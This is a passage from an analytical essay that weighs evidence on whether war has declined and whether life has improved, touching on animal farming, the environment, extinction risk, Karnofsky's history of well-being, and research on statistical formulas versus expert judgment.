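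Nygård and colleagues probably reached a different answer from Clauset because they modelled wars of every size rather than concentrating on the largest. Their finding is good evidence that wars have generally become less deadly, since it draws on dozens of wars, but it is much weaker evidence that another world war has become less likely, because there have been so few world wars.

The follow-up paper, *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, tries to compensate for the small number of wars by adding evidence from language. Pinker suggested looking at how often books use words such as "anti-war" and "pacifist". The paper combines the date when this frequency changed with the date of change estimated from battle deaths, giving each source a weight. It acknowledges that choosing such weights can be partly subjective. A larger problem is that attitudes to war could change without war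 becoming less deadly, so agreement between the dates would at best suggest a decline in violence.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of changes and included civil and colonial wars. Because adding dates always improves the fit, they used two different penalties for each added date and put most trust in the dates they found with both. In the Correlates of War data, they found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second. This supports the long peace mainly by showing how unusual the violence between those changes was. It does not show that the years since 1945 have been more peaceful than the 19th century.

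Whether the statistics show a decline in war depends on which wars are counted. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object that the Correlates of War list of interstate wars omits most colonial wars, because for the period before the 1920s it includes only states that Britain or France recognised. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the 19th century look far too peaceful. They prefer a newer database, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including colonial and civil wars fought between organised armies.

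This list has 203 wars in the 151 years up to 1950. At that rate, the next 61 years would have had about 82, but they had only 49. If the risk had not changed, the chance of so few wars would be less than one in 10,000. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the corresponding chance is a little over 3 percent. Spagat and colleagues could not rule out an unchanged risk for much larger wars, but they calculate that their test would often miss a real decline. Even for wars above the median size, the test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent drop in frequency.

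This is the best evidence that war has become less frequent, but the result is much weaker if the comparison is only with 1900 to 1950. Wars were rarer in that period than in the 19th century, though they included the two largest, and the chance of so few wars after 1950 is then 7 percent. Earlier studies of overlapping data had already picked out 1950, so testing that date again is not fully independent. Spagat and colleagues do offer a historical reason for the date, which is that the Korean War began that year, brought the great powers close to nuclear war and led them to keep their conflicts limited.

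Better medicine also makes battle deaths harder to interpret, because many soldiers who would once have died of their wounds now survive. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that part of the decline in battle deaths is therefore an illusion. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is a real part of the decline. Their reply is fair if we are measuring how many people die in war, but not if we are measuring how often people choose to fight. Spagat and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction, since battle deaths leave out soldiers who died of disease. In every American war before the Second World War, disease killed more soldiers than the enemy did.

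### Deaths, or the risk of dying?

The largest differences between studies often come from whether they divide deaths by world population. In the Project Mars data, wars killed almost one and a half times as many soldiers a year after 1950 as in the 19th century, but fewer than half as many relative to world population.

Cirillo and Taleb's figures show how much this matters over longer periods. The table uses their middle estimates of deaths, which include many civilians. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

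| Conflict | Deaths | World population | Share killed | Share killed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 202 million | 18.8% | 0.31% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 240 million | 5.4% | 0.68% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 million | 1,777 million | 0.9% | 0.22% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 million | 2,307 million | 3.2% | 0.53% |

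The Second World War killed by far the most people. The wars of the Three Kingdoms killed a share of humanity six times as large, but they lasted ten times as long, so they killed a smaller share per year. The An Lushan rebellion killed the largest share per year of the four, but estimates of its death toll range from 8 million to 36 million. Pinker used the highest estimate, which is 15 percent of humanity by these population figures. With the lowest, the rebellion killed a smaller share per year than the Second World War.

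Dividing war deaths by population gives a rough estimate of a person's risk of dying in war. Criminologists calculate murder rates for the same reason. Spagat and colleagues point out that India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador in 2018, but less than a sixteenth of its homicide rate. Someone deciding which country was safer to live in would want to know the rate.

Clauset objects that dividing by population treats everyone in the world as contributing equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Because the world's population has grown, war will almost always seem to have declined by this measure, even if the number and size of wars stay the same. This is a good reason not to treat a falling rate as proof that people or governments have become more peaceful, but the rate can still describe the risk that people faced.

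The psychologist Robert Epstein raises a different objection, which Cirillo and Taleb endorse. He asks why anyone should be content with violence falling only relative to population, since by that logic two million war deaths in a world of nine billion could count as progress. This disagreement is about values, as is Kenny and Hickel's over how to count the poor.

Whether war appears to have declined depends heavily on whether deaths are divided by world population. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) analysed 570 wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Using the number of deaths, he found that the average estimated probability of a decline never rose above 37 percent, whichever year he chose as the turning point. When he divided deaths by world population, it rose above 66 percent, with 1947 as the most likely turning point. Fagan and colleagues also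 found clearer signs of a 1994 change, around the end of the Cold War, when they adjusted for population.

### The record number of conflicts in 2025

The newest figures are much worse. In June 2026, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University reported 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year, the most since 1992. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025.

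That total covers more than battles. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, breaks down the Uppsala data:

| Type of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Conflicts involving a state | about 153,000 |
| Attacks on civilians by governments or armed groups | about 76,500 |
| Fighting between non-state groups, such as drug cartels | about 14,500 |

Russia's war in Ukraine alone accounted for 94,700 deaths. Total deaths rose by about 57,000 from 188,000 in 2024, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), where Rustad works. Deaths from attacks on civilians rose by more than that, about 62,000, mostly because of massacres in Sudan, so deaths from the other two types of violence combined must have fallen slightly. The Stockholm institute SIPRI, which makes its own count, reports that total deaths fell from 249,000 to 238,000. It agrees that conflicts between states doubled, but its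 count went from three to six.

The number of conflicts is also a poor measure of how violent the world is. Uppsala counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year, so a border clash can count as much as the war in Ukraine. One country can also add several conflicts to the total, as Myanmar did when it added five.

These figures show that the fall in civil war and terrorism since the Cold War, one of the declines described in *Better Angels*, has ended. Pinker had called this decline more tentative than the long peace. Rustad reports that conflicts involving states killed more people in the past five years than in the previous twenty.

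The new figures don't show a return to the violence of the first half of the 20th century. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 244,600 deaths is a rate of about 3 per 100,000, compared with about 530 in an average year of the Second World War. The wartime rate includes more deaths from hunger and disease, but these can't account for most of the difference. None of the eight conflicts between states was a war between two great powers, so the long peace in Gaddis's original sense has continued. A few bad years also don't prove that the underlying risk has risen, for the same reason that a few quiet decades couldn't prove that it had fallen.

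The increase in conflicts between states is still worrying because of how such wars can escalate. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly changes in battle deaths within wars since 1946. Deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold within a year, and were about equally likely to fall by as much. But civil wars tended to subside once they became very large, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Most of the 65 conflicts the Uppsala program counted were civil wars, but the eight between states are the most likely to grow into the kind of war that dominates the long-run average.

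## What do the statistics leave out, and would it change the verdict?

Even if the statistics on child deaths, poverty and war are all accurate, life could have become worse in ways they don't cover. In 2000 a posthumous book by the economist Julian Simon presented 146 tabulations of encouraging trends, including longer lives and more orchestras in American cities. According to The New York Review of Books, his widow, Rita Simon, wrote a dissenting preface pointing out that governments had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the same century. The magazine's review concludes that there is "no evident method" for weighing gains of one kind against losses of another.

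Gray went further in his review of *Enlightenment Now* and said that Pinker's figures "settle nothing", since everything depends on what they include and how people interpret them. That is too strong, because the figures do show whether fewer children die, though they can't show whether life as a whole has improved if they omit something important. Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, took the vitriol of such reviews as evidence that the book was needed, which doesn't answer the objection. A better reply would be to check whether anyone can measure each alleged omission, and whether it could plausibly reverse the verdict that people live much better than they did two centuries ago.

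In 2019 Pinker replied to the charge of cherry-picking. He had begun with longevity, prosperity and education, which he said every thinker on progress accepts, and added violence, oppression, bigotry and happiness. He used public datasets and showed each from its first year to its latest, so setbacks such as the American opioid epidemic were visible. This is a good defence against the charge of picking convenient years, but a weaker one against Berggren's complaint about *Factfulness* that the choice of subjects tilts the result, because a complete series on one subject doesn't show what happened in another. Pinker also claimed that a new definition can shift a line but cannot turn a steep rise into a steep fall. Chinese poverty looks like a counterexample, since it fell when measured against one poverty line and rose when measured against another.

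### Farmed animals

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses UN data. That is almost eleven for every person on Earth. The total was 1.85 percent higher than in 2023, while the human population grew 0.87 percent. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* shows that the annual number has risen continuously over sixty years.

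Tracking only tonnes of meat badly underestimates the growth in the number of animals. *Nine Food Production Patterns*, by the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, reports that meat production has risen almost five-fold since 1961, while the number of animals has risen almost ten-fold because farmers have shifted towards chickens.

Statisticians still record fish by weight. In *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023) converted tonnes into individuals using estimates of each species' weight at slaughter. They estimated that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019 (range 78 to 171 billion), nine times as many as in 1990. The UN count of land animals leaves out some animals altogether, such as male chicks killed by the egg industry. The totals quoted in *Defining a Farmed Animal* (Javanaud and Poore, 2026) range from 80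 billion to 3 trillion animals a year because each source counts different things.

Farmed animals' living conditions are harder to measure than their numbers, and no regularly updated source tracks those conditions. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) relies on rough estimates by the Sentience Institute, a research group. By these estimates, 74 percent of land livestock, or about 23 billion animals at any one time, live on factory farms, as do about 111 billion fish. The American definition of a factory farm depends on how many animals it confines and for how long, but not on how much space each has.

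Whether all this reverses the verdict depends on how much an animal's suffering counts. Suppose that each of today's 8.2 billion people is one unit better off per year than someone in 1800, and that each factory-farmed animal's life is bad by some fraction of a unit per year. Ignore the much smaller number of farm animals in 1800. The suffering cancels the human gain when that fraction reaches

8.2 / 23 ≈ 0.36 for land animals alone

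8.2 / 134 ≈ 0.06 with fish included

The Sentience Institute's range for fish, 39 to 216 billion, puts the second threshold between about 0.13 and 0.03. But people disagree far more about the fraction itself. It is zero for someone who thinks chickens don't matter and very high for someone who thinks a caged hen suffers as much as a person would in the same position. Science can help with questions such as whether fish feel pain, but it can't show how much their pain should count, or whether it makes sense to add up human gains and animal suffering at all.

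Pinker would still call a change progress if it left most of humanity better off. He borrows a test from Barack Obama, who asked when people would choose to live if they didn't know who they would be. The expected answer is "now". But if they could also be a farmed land animal, they would have a nearly 60 percent chance of living on a factory farm today, and "now" would be a much less obvious choice.

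Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, agrees with Pinker that human life has improved. But in his series *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he calls factory farming "a massive negative development" and leaves animals out of his summary charts because he finds the combined result for humans and animals too hard to judge. If the verdict is meant to cover all creatures that can suffer, and not only humans, counting farmed animals could easily reverse it.

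### Damage to nature

Pinker concedes more about the environment than about any other subject. He writes that nobody would suggest it has improved over the past 250 years, and that many of humanity's gains "came at the expense of the planet". He could not plot the environment's overall state because no long-term global measure exists. He relied instead on the Environmental Performance Index, which had improved over about a decade in 178 of 180 countries.

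An index like this has two weaknesses as an answer to the critics. It combines many aspects of the environment, so its designers have already decided how much each should count. Performance can also improve while damage accumulates. A country that used to clear 2 percent of its forest each year and now clears 1 percent is doing better, but it is still losing forest.

Pinker also graphed five environmental trends. The graph of carbon dioxide emissions was alarming, and the other four, on subjects such as oil spills and protected areas, were encouraging. He said he wanted to counter the "relentless fatalism" of environmental journalism, not to summarise the state of the environment. That is a legitimate aim, but his explanation largely confirms the complaint that he selected graphs to make a point.

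More indicators would help measure environmental damage, since researchers can count species, map forests and test rivers. Some of the damage already appears in human statistics, such as deaths from air pollution. The rest may harm people later, a risk that today's figures don't yet show. The loss of a species may also be bad in itself, even if no human is worse off. Someone who strongly believes this could accept all of Pinker's graphs about people and still reject his verdict that the world has improved.

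### Freedom and inequality

*It's Not As Bad As All That*, Kenny's admiring review of *Enlightenment Now*, repeats some of the book's figures on political freedom. Two centuries ago, one person in a hundred lived in a democracy, while by 2018 two-thirds lived in broadly democratic countries. In 1900 women could vote in only one country, and now they can vote almost everywhere that men can. These figures are crude, because a country can hold elections and still treat its minorities or prisoners badly. But Gray's example of the millions in American prisons doesn't show that freedom can't be counted, since prisoners are easy to count and their number can be plotted next to the number of voters.

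Kenny himself cautions that "all good things don't necessarily go together". Much of the recent progress in income, health and education took place in countries that restrict liberty and free expression, such as China and Ethiopia. This bears less on whether there was progress than on how to explain it, since Pinker credits the values of the Enlightenment. If people became healthier and richer while remaining as unfree as before, they were still better off. Only a loss of freedom would have to be weighed against those gains.

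Some countries have seen such losses. Pinker reported a record number of democracies in 2018, but in 2024 Bergh found that the share of people living in one was shrinking. Including freedom strengthens the case for progress over the past two centuries, which saw the abolition of slavery and the end of most colonial rule, but weakens it over the last decade.

Economic inequality is a different sort of omission because Pinker left it out deliberately. He argues that it "is not itself a dimension of human progress" and that people should object to unfairness instead. Kenny answers that a tradition going back at least to Rousseau treats unequal outcomes as bad in themselves. The New York Review of Books adds that people mainly object to how the very rich got their money and to the political power it gives them. Economists have plenty of data on inequality, so Pinker and these critics disagree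 about whether it belongs among the measures of progress.

### Loneliness and meaning

Critics of *Enlightenment Now* blamed modern societies for an epidemic of loneliness, depression and despair. Pinker answered with surveys and the worldwide suicide rate. In 49 of 69 countries with repeated surveys, people reported being happier in the latest one than in the first. Estimated rates of mental illness and addiction had barely changed in 26 years. He accused American writers of starting their graphs of suicide in 1999, when the US rate was unusually low. His own figure, a 38 percent fall worldwide since 1994, is open to the same complaint if the worldwide rate was unusually high that year.

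In his instalment on the industrial era, Karnofsky finds less improvement than Pinker does. He reports that suicide rates have mostly not changed since 1950 and that deaths from drug use have risen since 1990. The evidence on friendship is thin but mildly reassuring. American high-school students reported less loneliness than students did in 1977, and the sociologist Claude Fischer found that Americans' ties to family and friends changed little between the 1970s and the 2000s. These findings don't support the idea of a long-running loneliness epidemic, but they are too old to show what has happened since the pandemic.

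Nobody has comparable data on whether people found their lives meaningful in 1800. Karnofsky marks the trends in meaning, job satisfaction and the quality of romantic relationships as unknown. He guesses that all three have improved, at least in rich countries, because people now have more choice of partners, jobs and causes. He adds that characters in older television shows seem to treat their partners as more of a burden, but admits that such impressions are unreliable. He had set out to rely on systematic data because he distrusted impressions like these, but he had only impressions to go on when judging the trend in meaning.

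Karnofsky's other argument is that nearly everything we can measure has improved or stayed flat, so the rest probably has too. This works only if the things people measure are a fair sample of the things that matter, and he himself notices a reason to doubt that they are in the case of murder. Homicide rates in Europe fall from the moment the records begin, and he suspects that the same thing led states to record killings and to prevent them. If governments mostly measure the problems they are trying to solve, measured problems will improve more than unmeasured ones.

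Researchers could survey people about meaning every year from now on, but they can't survey past generations for comparison. The loss of meaning would also have to be enormous to reverse the verdict. According to Kenny, even the richest regions once lost a third of their children before their fifth birthday, whereas the poorest countries now lose 6 percent. Someone could still believe that life in the old villages was worth that many child deaths, and no survey would prove them wrong, but they should have to state that tradeoff openly.

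### Catastrophes that have not happened

A nuclear war that hasn't happened adds nothing to death counts, however likely it was. Extinction risk is even harder to measure from the past, because anyone who studies history lives in a world where humanity has survived. They would find no past human extinctions whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

*Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment NOW (2018)*, in the journal Metascience, blames today's global problems partly on the flawed ideas of science and reason that it finds in Pinker's book. A simpler version of this charge doesn't depend on any philosophy of science. The growth of knowledge that saved children also produced nuclear weapons, and the statistics count the saved children but not the risk of nuclear war.

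A very small risk could outweigh a very large gain. If children still died at the rate of 1990, about 12 million would have died in 2024 instead of 4.9 million, so the improvement saves roughly 7.35 million lives a year. An added risk of extinction would cost as many lives on average if its yearly probability were

7.35 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0009, or about one in 1,100

Humanity would typically survive such a risk for about a thousand years, so its survival since 1945 is almost no evidence against a risk of that size. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Whether averaging over possible futures is the right way to compare a risk with lives already saved is a question about values.

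Indirect indicators exist, but they don't measure the probability of nuclear war. Kenny's review reports that countries have cut their nuclear stockpiles by 85 percent from the peak. The cuts are good news, especially for how destructive a war could be, but the remaining weapons may still be enough for a catastrophe, and the chance of someone using them also depends on alliances, accidents and leaders. The New York Review of Books calls the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in the late 1940s, "only a gimmick" because it registers nothing but the foreboding of a panel of experts, although it appears to measure danger directly.

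Informed judgment about such risks can also go out of date quickly. In 2019 Pinker dismissed the fear that AI might wipe people out. He argued that neural networks understood almost nothing, and cited experts who believed the technology had stalled. He wrote that a translation network could not paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it. Language models now do both routinely, so one of Pinker's reasons for dismissing the fear no longer holds, though that doesn't prove the fear correct.

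Unmeasured risk could therefore reverse the verdict, at least for someone who judges a period by its prospects as well as by how people live in it. More data on the past won't settle the question, and estimates of the risk will depend heavily on judgment.

### Why no data supply the weights

Even if researchers measured everything on the critics' list, they would still have to combine the results. In this invented example, three dimensions of life improve and one gets worse, all scored on a common scale.

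| Dimension | Change | Contribution if all four count equally | Contribution if community counts for 40% and the others for 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | +30 | +7.5 | +6 |
| Income | +40 | +10 | +8 |
| Schooling | +20 | +5 | +4 |
| Community | −50 | −12.5 | −20 |
| Overall | | +10 | −2 |

Life has improved overall under the first set of weights and got worse under the second. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, the result switches between improvement and decline when community counts for 37.5 percent. Better measurements could change the second column of the table, but they could not show whether community should count for 25 percent or 40 percent.

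Putting indicators on a common scale also involves a hidden choice about how to express each one. Between 1990 and 2024, the share of children who die before the age of five fell by 60 percent. Equivalently, the share who survive rose from 90.65 to 96.26 percent, an increase of only 6 percent. An index that adds up percentage changes would give this improvement ten times as much influence if it used the death rate rather than the survival rate, even if its designer had weighted all indicators equally.

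If at least one dimension improves and none gets worse, there is no need to choose weights, because any set of positive weights gives the same answer. This becomes rarer as the list of dimensions grows. If each dimension had a 90 percent chance of improving, independently of the others, the chance that all of them improved would be 73 percent for a list of three but only 19 percent for a list of sixteen.

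Karnofsky's list for the industrial era has sixteen dimensions. By his account, eleven improved, though he has reservations about violence and the evidence on several others is thin. Mental health stayed roughly flat, drug problems got worse, and three trends are unknown. So even with a list this favourable, reaching a verdict requires weighting the dimensions. The weights can be rough, because hardly anyone thinks the rise in drug deaths outweighs the combined gains in health, food and schooling. The choice of weights decides the verdict only when what got worse is very large or matters very much to the person judging, as with factory farming or the risk of extinction.

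### Karnofsky's attempt at the whole of history

Most graphs of progress also leave out most of the past. Karnofsky found that only six of the 73 figures he checked in *Enlightenment Now* begin before 1700. He wanted to know whether life tends to improve as people gain knowledge and power, or whether the last two centuries are an exception. He found no comprehensive study, so he assembled what evidence he could.

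Karnofsky's *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* covers the time before farming, drawing mainly on foraging societies that anthropologists have studied in recent times. Karnofsky assumes that earlier people lived in similar ways, which is uncertain. His *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* covers the years from the first farms to about 1800.

| Period | Karnofsky's conclusion | Main evidence |
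|---|---|---|
| Before about 10,000 BCE | Worse than in rich countries today, but probably better than under early farming | About 35% of children died before 15; people were short, which suggests poor nutrition; violent deaths were common |
| The rise of farming | Probably a decline | More hierarchy and slavery, perhaps double the rate of violent death, no clear gain in health |
| From then to about 1300 | Largely unknown; he calls it the "mystery period" | Incomes rose at some point, but height and child mortality look flat where there are data |
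| About 1300 to 1800 | Probably some improvement | Homicide fell in Europe, incomes grew, governments began to ban torture |
| Since about 1800 | Rapid improvement to the highest level ever, for humans only | Most of his sixteen dimensions |

If this is roughly right, then for about 10,000 years people acquired better tools and larger buildings without clearly living better. Karnofsky concludes that "life has gotten better" mostly describes a few hundred years in which more and more people got their basic needs met. He thinks it is a mistake to infer from it that further gains in science and technology will keep making life better. He also says new evidence could easily change his mind in either direction. If data showed that foragers were much happier than he assumes, he might conclude that technological progress had done more harm than good.

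Karnofsky also drew a single curve of the quality of life since 300,000 years ago, which illustrates the weighting problem. He based it mainly on income per person. He then assumed that 75 percent of people before farming lived in nomadic, fairly equal groups, and treated that way of life as equivalent to having four times their income. He calls this "somewhat arbitrary" and explains that he wanted quality of life before farming to come out well below today's level, because he believes it was. The curve therefore reflects his judgment and can't serve as evidence for it. He deserves credit for disclosing this in a footnote, since designers of other indices make similar choices that readers rarely see.

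### What intuition can add

Most of these omissions came to light because someone looked at charts of rising indicators and felt that something was missing. For Rita Simon it was the victims of dictators, for Gray it was prisoners and animals, and for Gopnik it was the closeness of small towns. Such intuitions are useful because a dataset doesn't list the things nobody thought to include. In several cases, the right response is to find or create another indicator.

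But people who rely on intuition also overlook things. Until 2024, Faunalytics counted only chickens, pigs, sheep and cows, the animals its readers usually campaign for. Then its researchers included every species in the UN data. Though they had devoted their careers to animals, they were surprised to find that slaughterhouses killed about 4.2 billion ducks in 2024, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

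Intuition is much less helpful for judging the size of an omission. People can be sure that a town lost something when neighbours stopped visiting each other, and they may well be right. But to reach a verdict in the invented example above, they would also have to know whether community counts for more or less than 37.5 percent of a good life, and a sense of loss gives them no number to compare with that threshold.

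## When indicators and human judgment disagree, which has been right?

In more than seventy years of psychological research, simple arithmetic has usually combined several pieces of information into one verdict at least as well as people have. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success or a return to crime. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009).

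In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts did in 6 to 16 percent. Meehl put the experts' share at no more than 5 percent in a preface that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In many of the other studies the two did about equally well, but an expert costs much more than a formula.

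Even a crude formula can predict better than expert judgment. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) compared two ways of predicting how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students some years after admitting them. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dawes also put each student's test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of their previous college on a common scale and added the three together. This total had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Dawes reports similar results from other studies.

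| What people predicted | Average judge | Formula with random weights | Formula with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Dawes and a colleague chose only the direction of each item in the random formulas, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, and left the weights to chance. The judges still did worse than the formulas, though none of the formulas was very good, since even a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64 percent of the variance unexplained.

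In the newest research on crime, scoring tools also did better than unaided judgment. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, combined 31 studies covering 45,673 judgments of how likely people were to offend. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the result held after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. In medical diagnosis, however, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas were rarely better than doctors. When one method missed fewer cases, it was generally because it ruled out the disease in fewer people.

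### Why formulas win

The main weakness of human judges is inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each one that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. For 26 of the 29, the formula's diagnoses were more accurate than the clinician's own. The formula can do better because it always applies the same weights, while a person may judge the same case differently from one day to the next.

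The Illinois students give a rough idea of how much this matters. Their predictions of grades had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real ones, while formulas that imitated them reached 0.50. If the part of a prediction that the formula doesn't capture is pure noise, then

0.33 = 0.50 × √(share of the variance that is consistent)

share that is consistent = (0.33 / 0.50)² ≈ 0.44

More than half of the variation in the students' predictions would then have been noise.

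People are much better at deciding what to look at than at combining what they see. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients would live, but a formula that used the features the same doctors had recorded did. Critics who noticed what the charts of progress left out were also using the skill of deciding what to look at.

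Meehl allowed one important exception, in which an expert knows a rare and decisive fact and can therefore do better than any rule based on ordinary cases. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

People often make exceptions to a score when they shouldn't. Many tools for assessing offenders let staff change the risk level that the score implies. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) measured how these changes affected accuracy, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend. A coin toss would score 0.5. For the people whose levels staff had changed, accuracy fell from 0.674 to 0.593, a loss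 of nearly half of the tool's advantage over a coin toss.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works. They expected to disagree when they wrote a paper together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is recognition, and that it develops only where the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people have had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

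Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but share prices already reflect any useful public information, so practice teaches them little.

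People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein recall an early 20th-century doctor who seemed remarkably good at predicting which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. He no doubt felt very sure of his intuition, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut.

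Judgments about where a civilization is heading meet neither condition. History doesn't repeat itself often enough to provide reliable cues, and nobody lives long enough to learn from centuries of feedback. In a long study of political and economic forecasts, Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at distant predictions than untrained newspaper readers.

But this only partly favours indicators. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast far ahead, and a formula faces the same difficulty. Dawes notes that statisticians may need 15 or 20 past cases for each item in a formula before their calculated weights beat equal ones. They have thousands of past students or prisoners to study, but only one industrial civilization.

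People may also have skilled intuitions about some parts of a subject and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and give the example of auditors, who are good with accounts but may be bad at spotting fraud. Similarly, someone who has lived in a village for forty years has had a lot of practice noticing which neighbours are reliable and what makes a week there pleasant or lonely, but has learned almost nothing from it about child deaths in Chad.

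### Progress has no agreed outcome

Researchers who compared experts with formulas could check the predictions against what happened, for example whether a patient relapsed or a student graduated. Nobody can do this for the claim that humanity has progressed, because it is partly a value judgment. The research therefore supports using indicators to establish and forecast facts, such as how many people will be poor in 2030, but it provides no evidence that they are better than intuition for judging what makes a life good.

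In some of the studies, human judgment was the standard for checking the predictions. The Oregon formula won because it better predicted what professors would later think of their students. Dawes also tested a formula for marital happiness: how often a couple made love minus how often they argued. Among 27 people in Oregon, the result had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were. If a couple scored badly but insisted that they were happy, the sensible conclusion would be that the formula had failed, because it was meant to predict the couple's own verdict.

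Dawes recommended formulas even for cases where nobody can measure the outcome. Universities, for example, would like to admit students who will flourish decades later, but they cannot yet observe that flourishing and can barely define it. Dawes argued that if they know ability and past achievement help, they might do better to add up scores for these than to rely on an overall impression. Adding up indicators of progress could work in a similar way, and it would make judgments more consistent.

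The method is safe only if the things being added tend to rise together. Suppose two people judge countries by health and community, scored on scales with the same spread. One counts health double and the other counts community double. If the correlation between health and community is *r*, the correlation between the two people's verdicts is

(4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

When health and community are unrelated, the correlation between the two people's verdicts is 0.80, which Dawes uses to show how little weights matter. When *r* is 0.5, it rises to 0.93. But if gains in health usually come with losses of community, so that *r* is −0.8, it drops to zero, and one person's verdicts don't help predict the other's. Rough weights are therefore good enough for health, income and schooling, which generally improve together. They are much less useful for settling how to weight the changes that Pinker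 and his critics disagree about, because the critics argue that some gains came at the expense of something else.

One way to handle such a dispute is to have different people judge the facts and the values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them, and everyone argued about particular bullets.

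Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, first asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. The policymakers wanted it to stop an attacker, cause as little serious injury as possible and not endanger bystanders. Ballistics experts then scored the available bullets on each criterion, without deciding how much each one mattered. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three criteria equally. The highest-scoring bullet was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure anyone seriously, and the city council accepted it.

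Denver was lucky that there was a bullet better than the old one in every respect, which meant the choice of weights didn't matter. If more stopping power had always meant worse injuries, the experts' scores would have clarified the conflict without resolving it.

### The Soviet Union's dying infants

The best-known success for an indicator is the French researcher Emmanuel Todd's prediction that the Soviet Union would collapse. According to TheArticle's *Defeat of the West*, Todd examined infant mortality, suicide, productivity and other figures in his 1976 book *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall"), and concluded that the country's stagnation would soon end in collapse. The publisher Little, Brown claims that generations of Kremlinologists "knew that Todd was wrong" until 1989. A publisher's advertising isn't a neutral source, but the Soviet Union did look powerful in 1976, and it was gone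 by the end of 1991.

Official Soviet infant mortality rose by more than a third between 1970 and 1975, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of a report by Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach. Moscow then stopped publishing the figure. Feshbach estimated that it might have reached 40 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with fewer than 13 in western Europe. Yet Soviet citizens seemed to have more calories, education and doctors per person than western Europeans. The country looked impressive when judged by what it supplied, but the number of people dying suggested that something had gone badly wrong.

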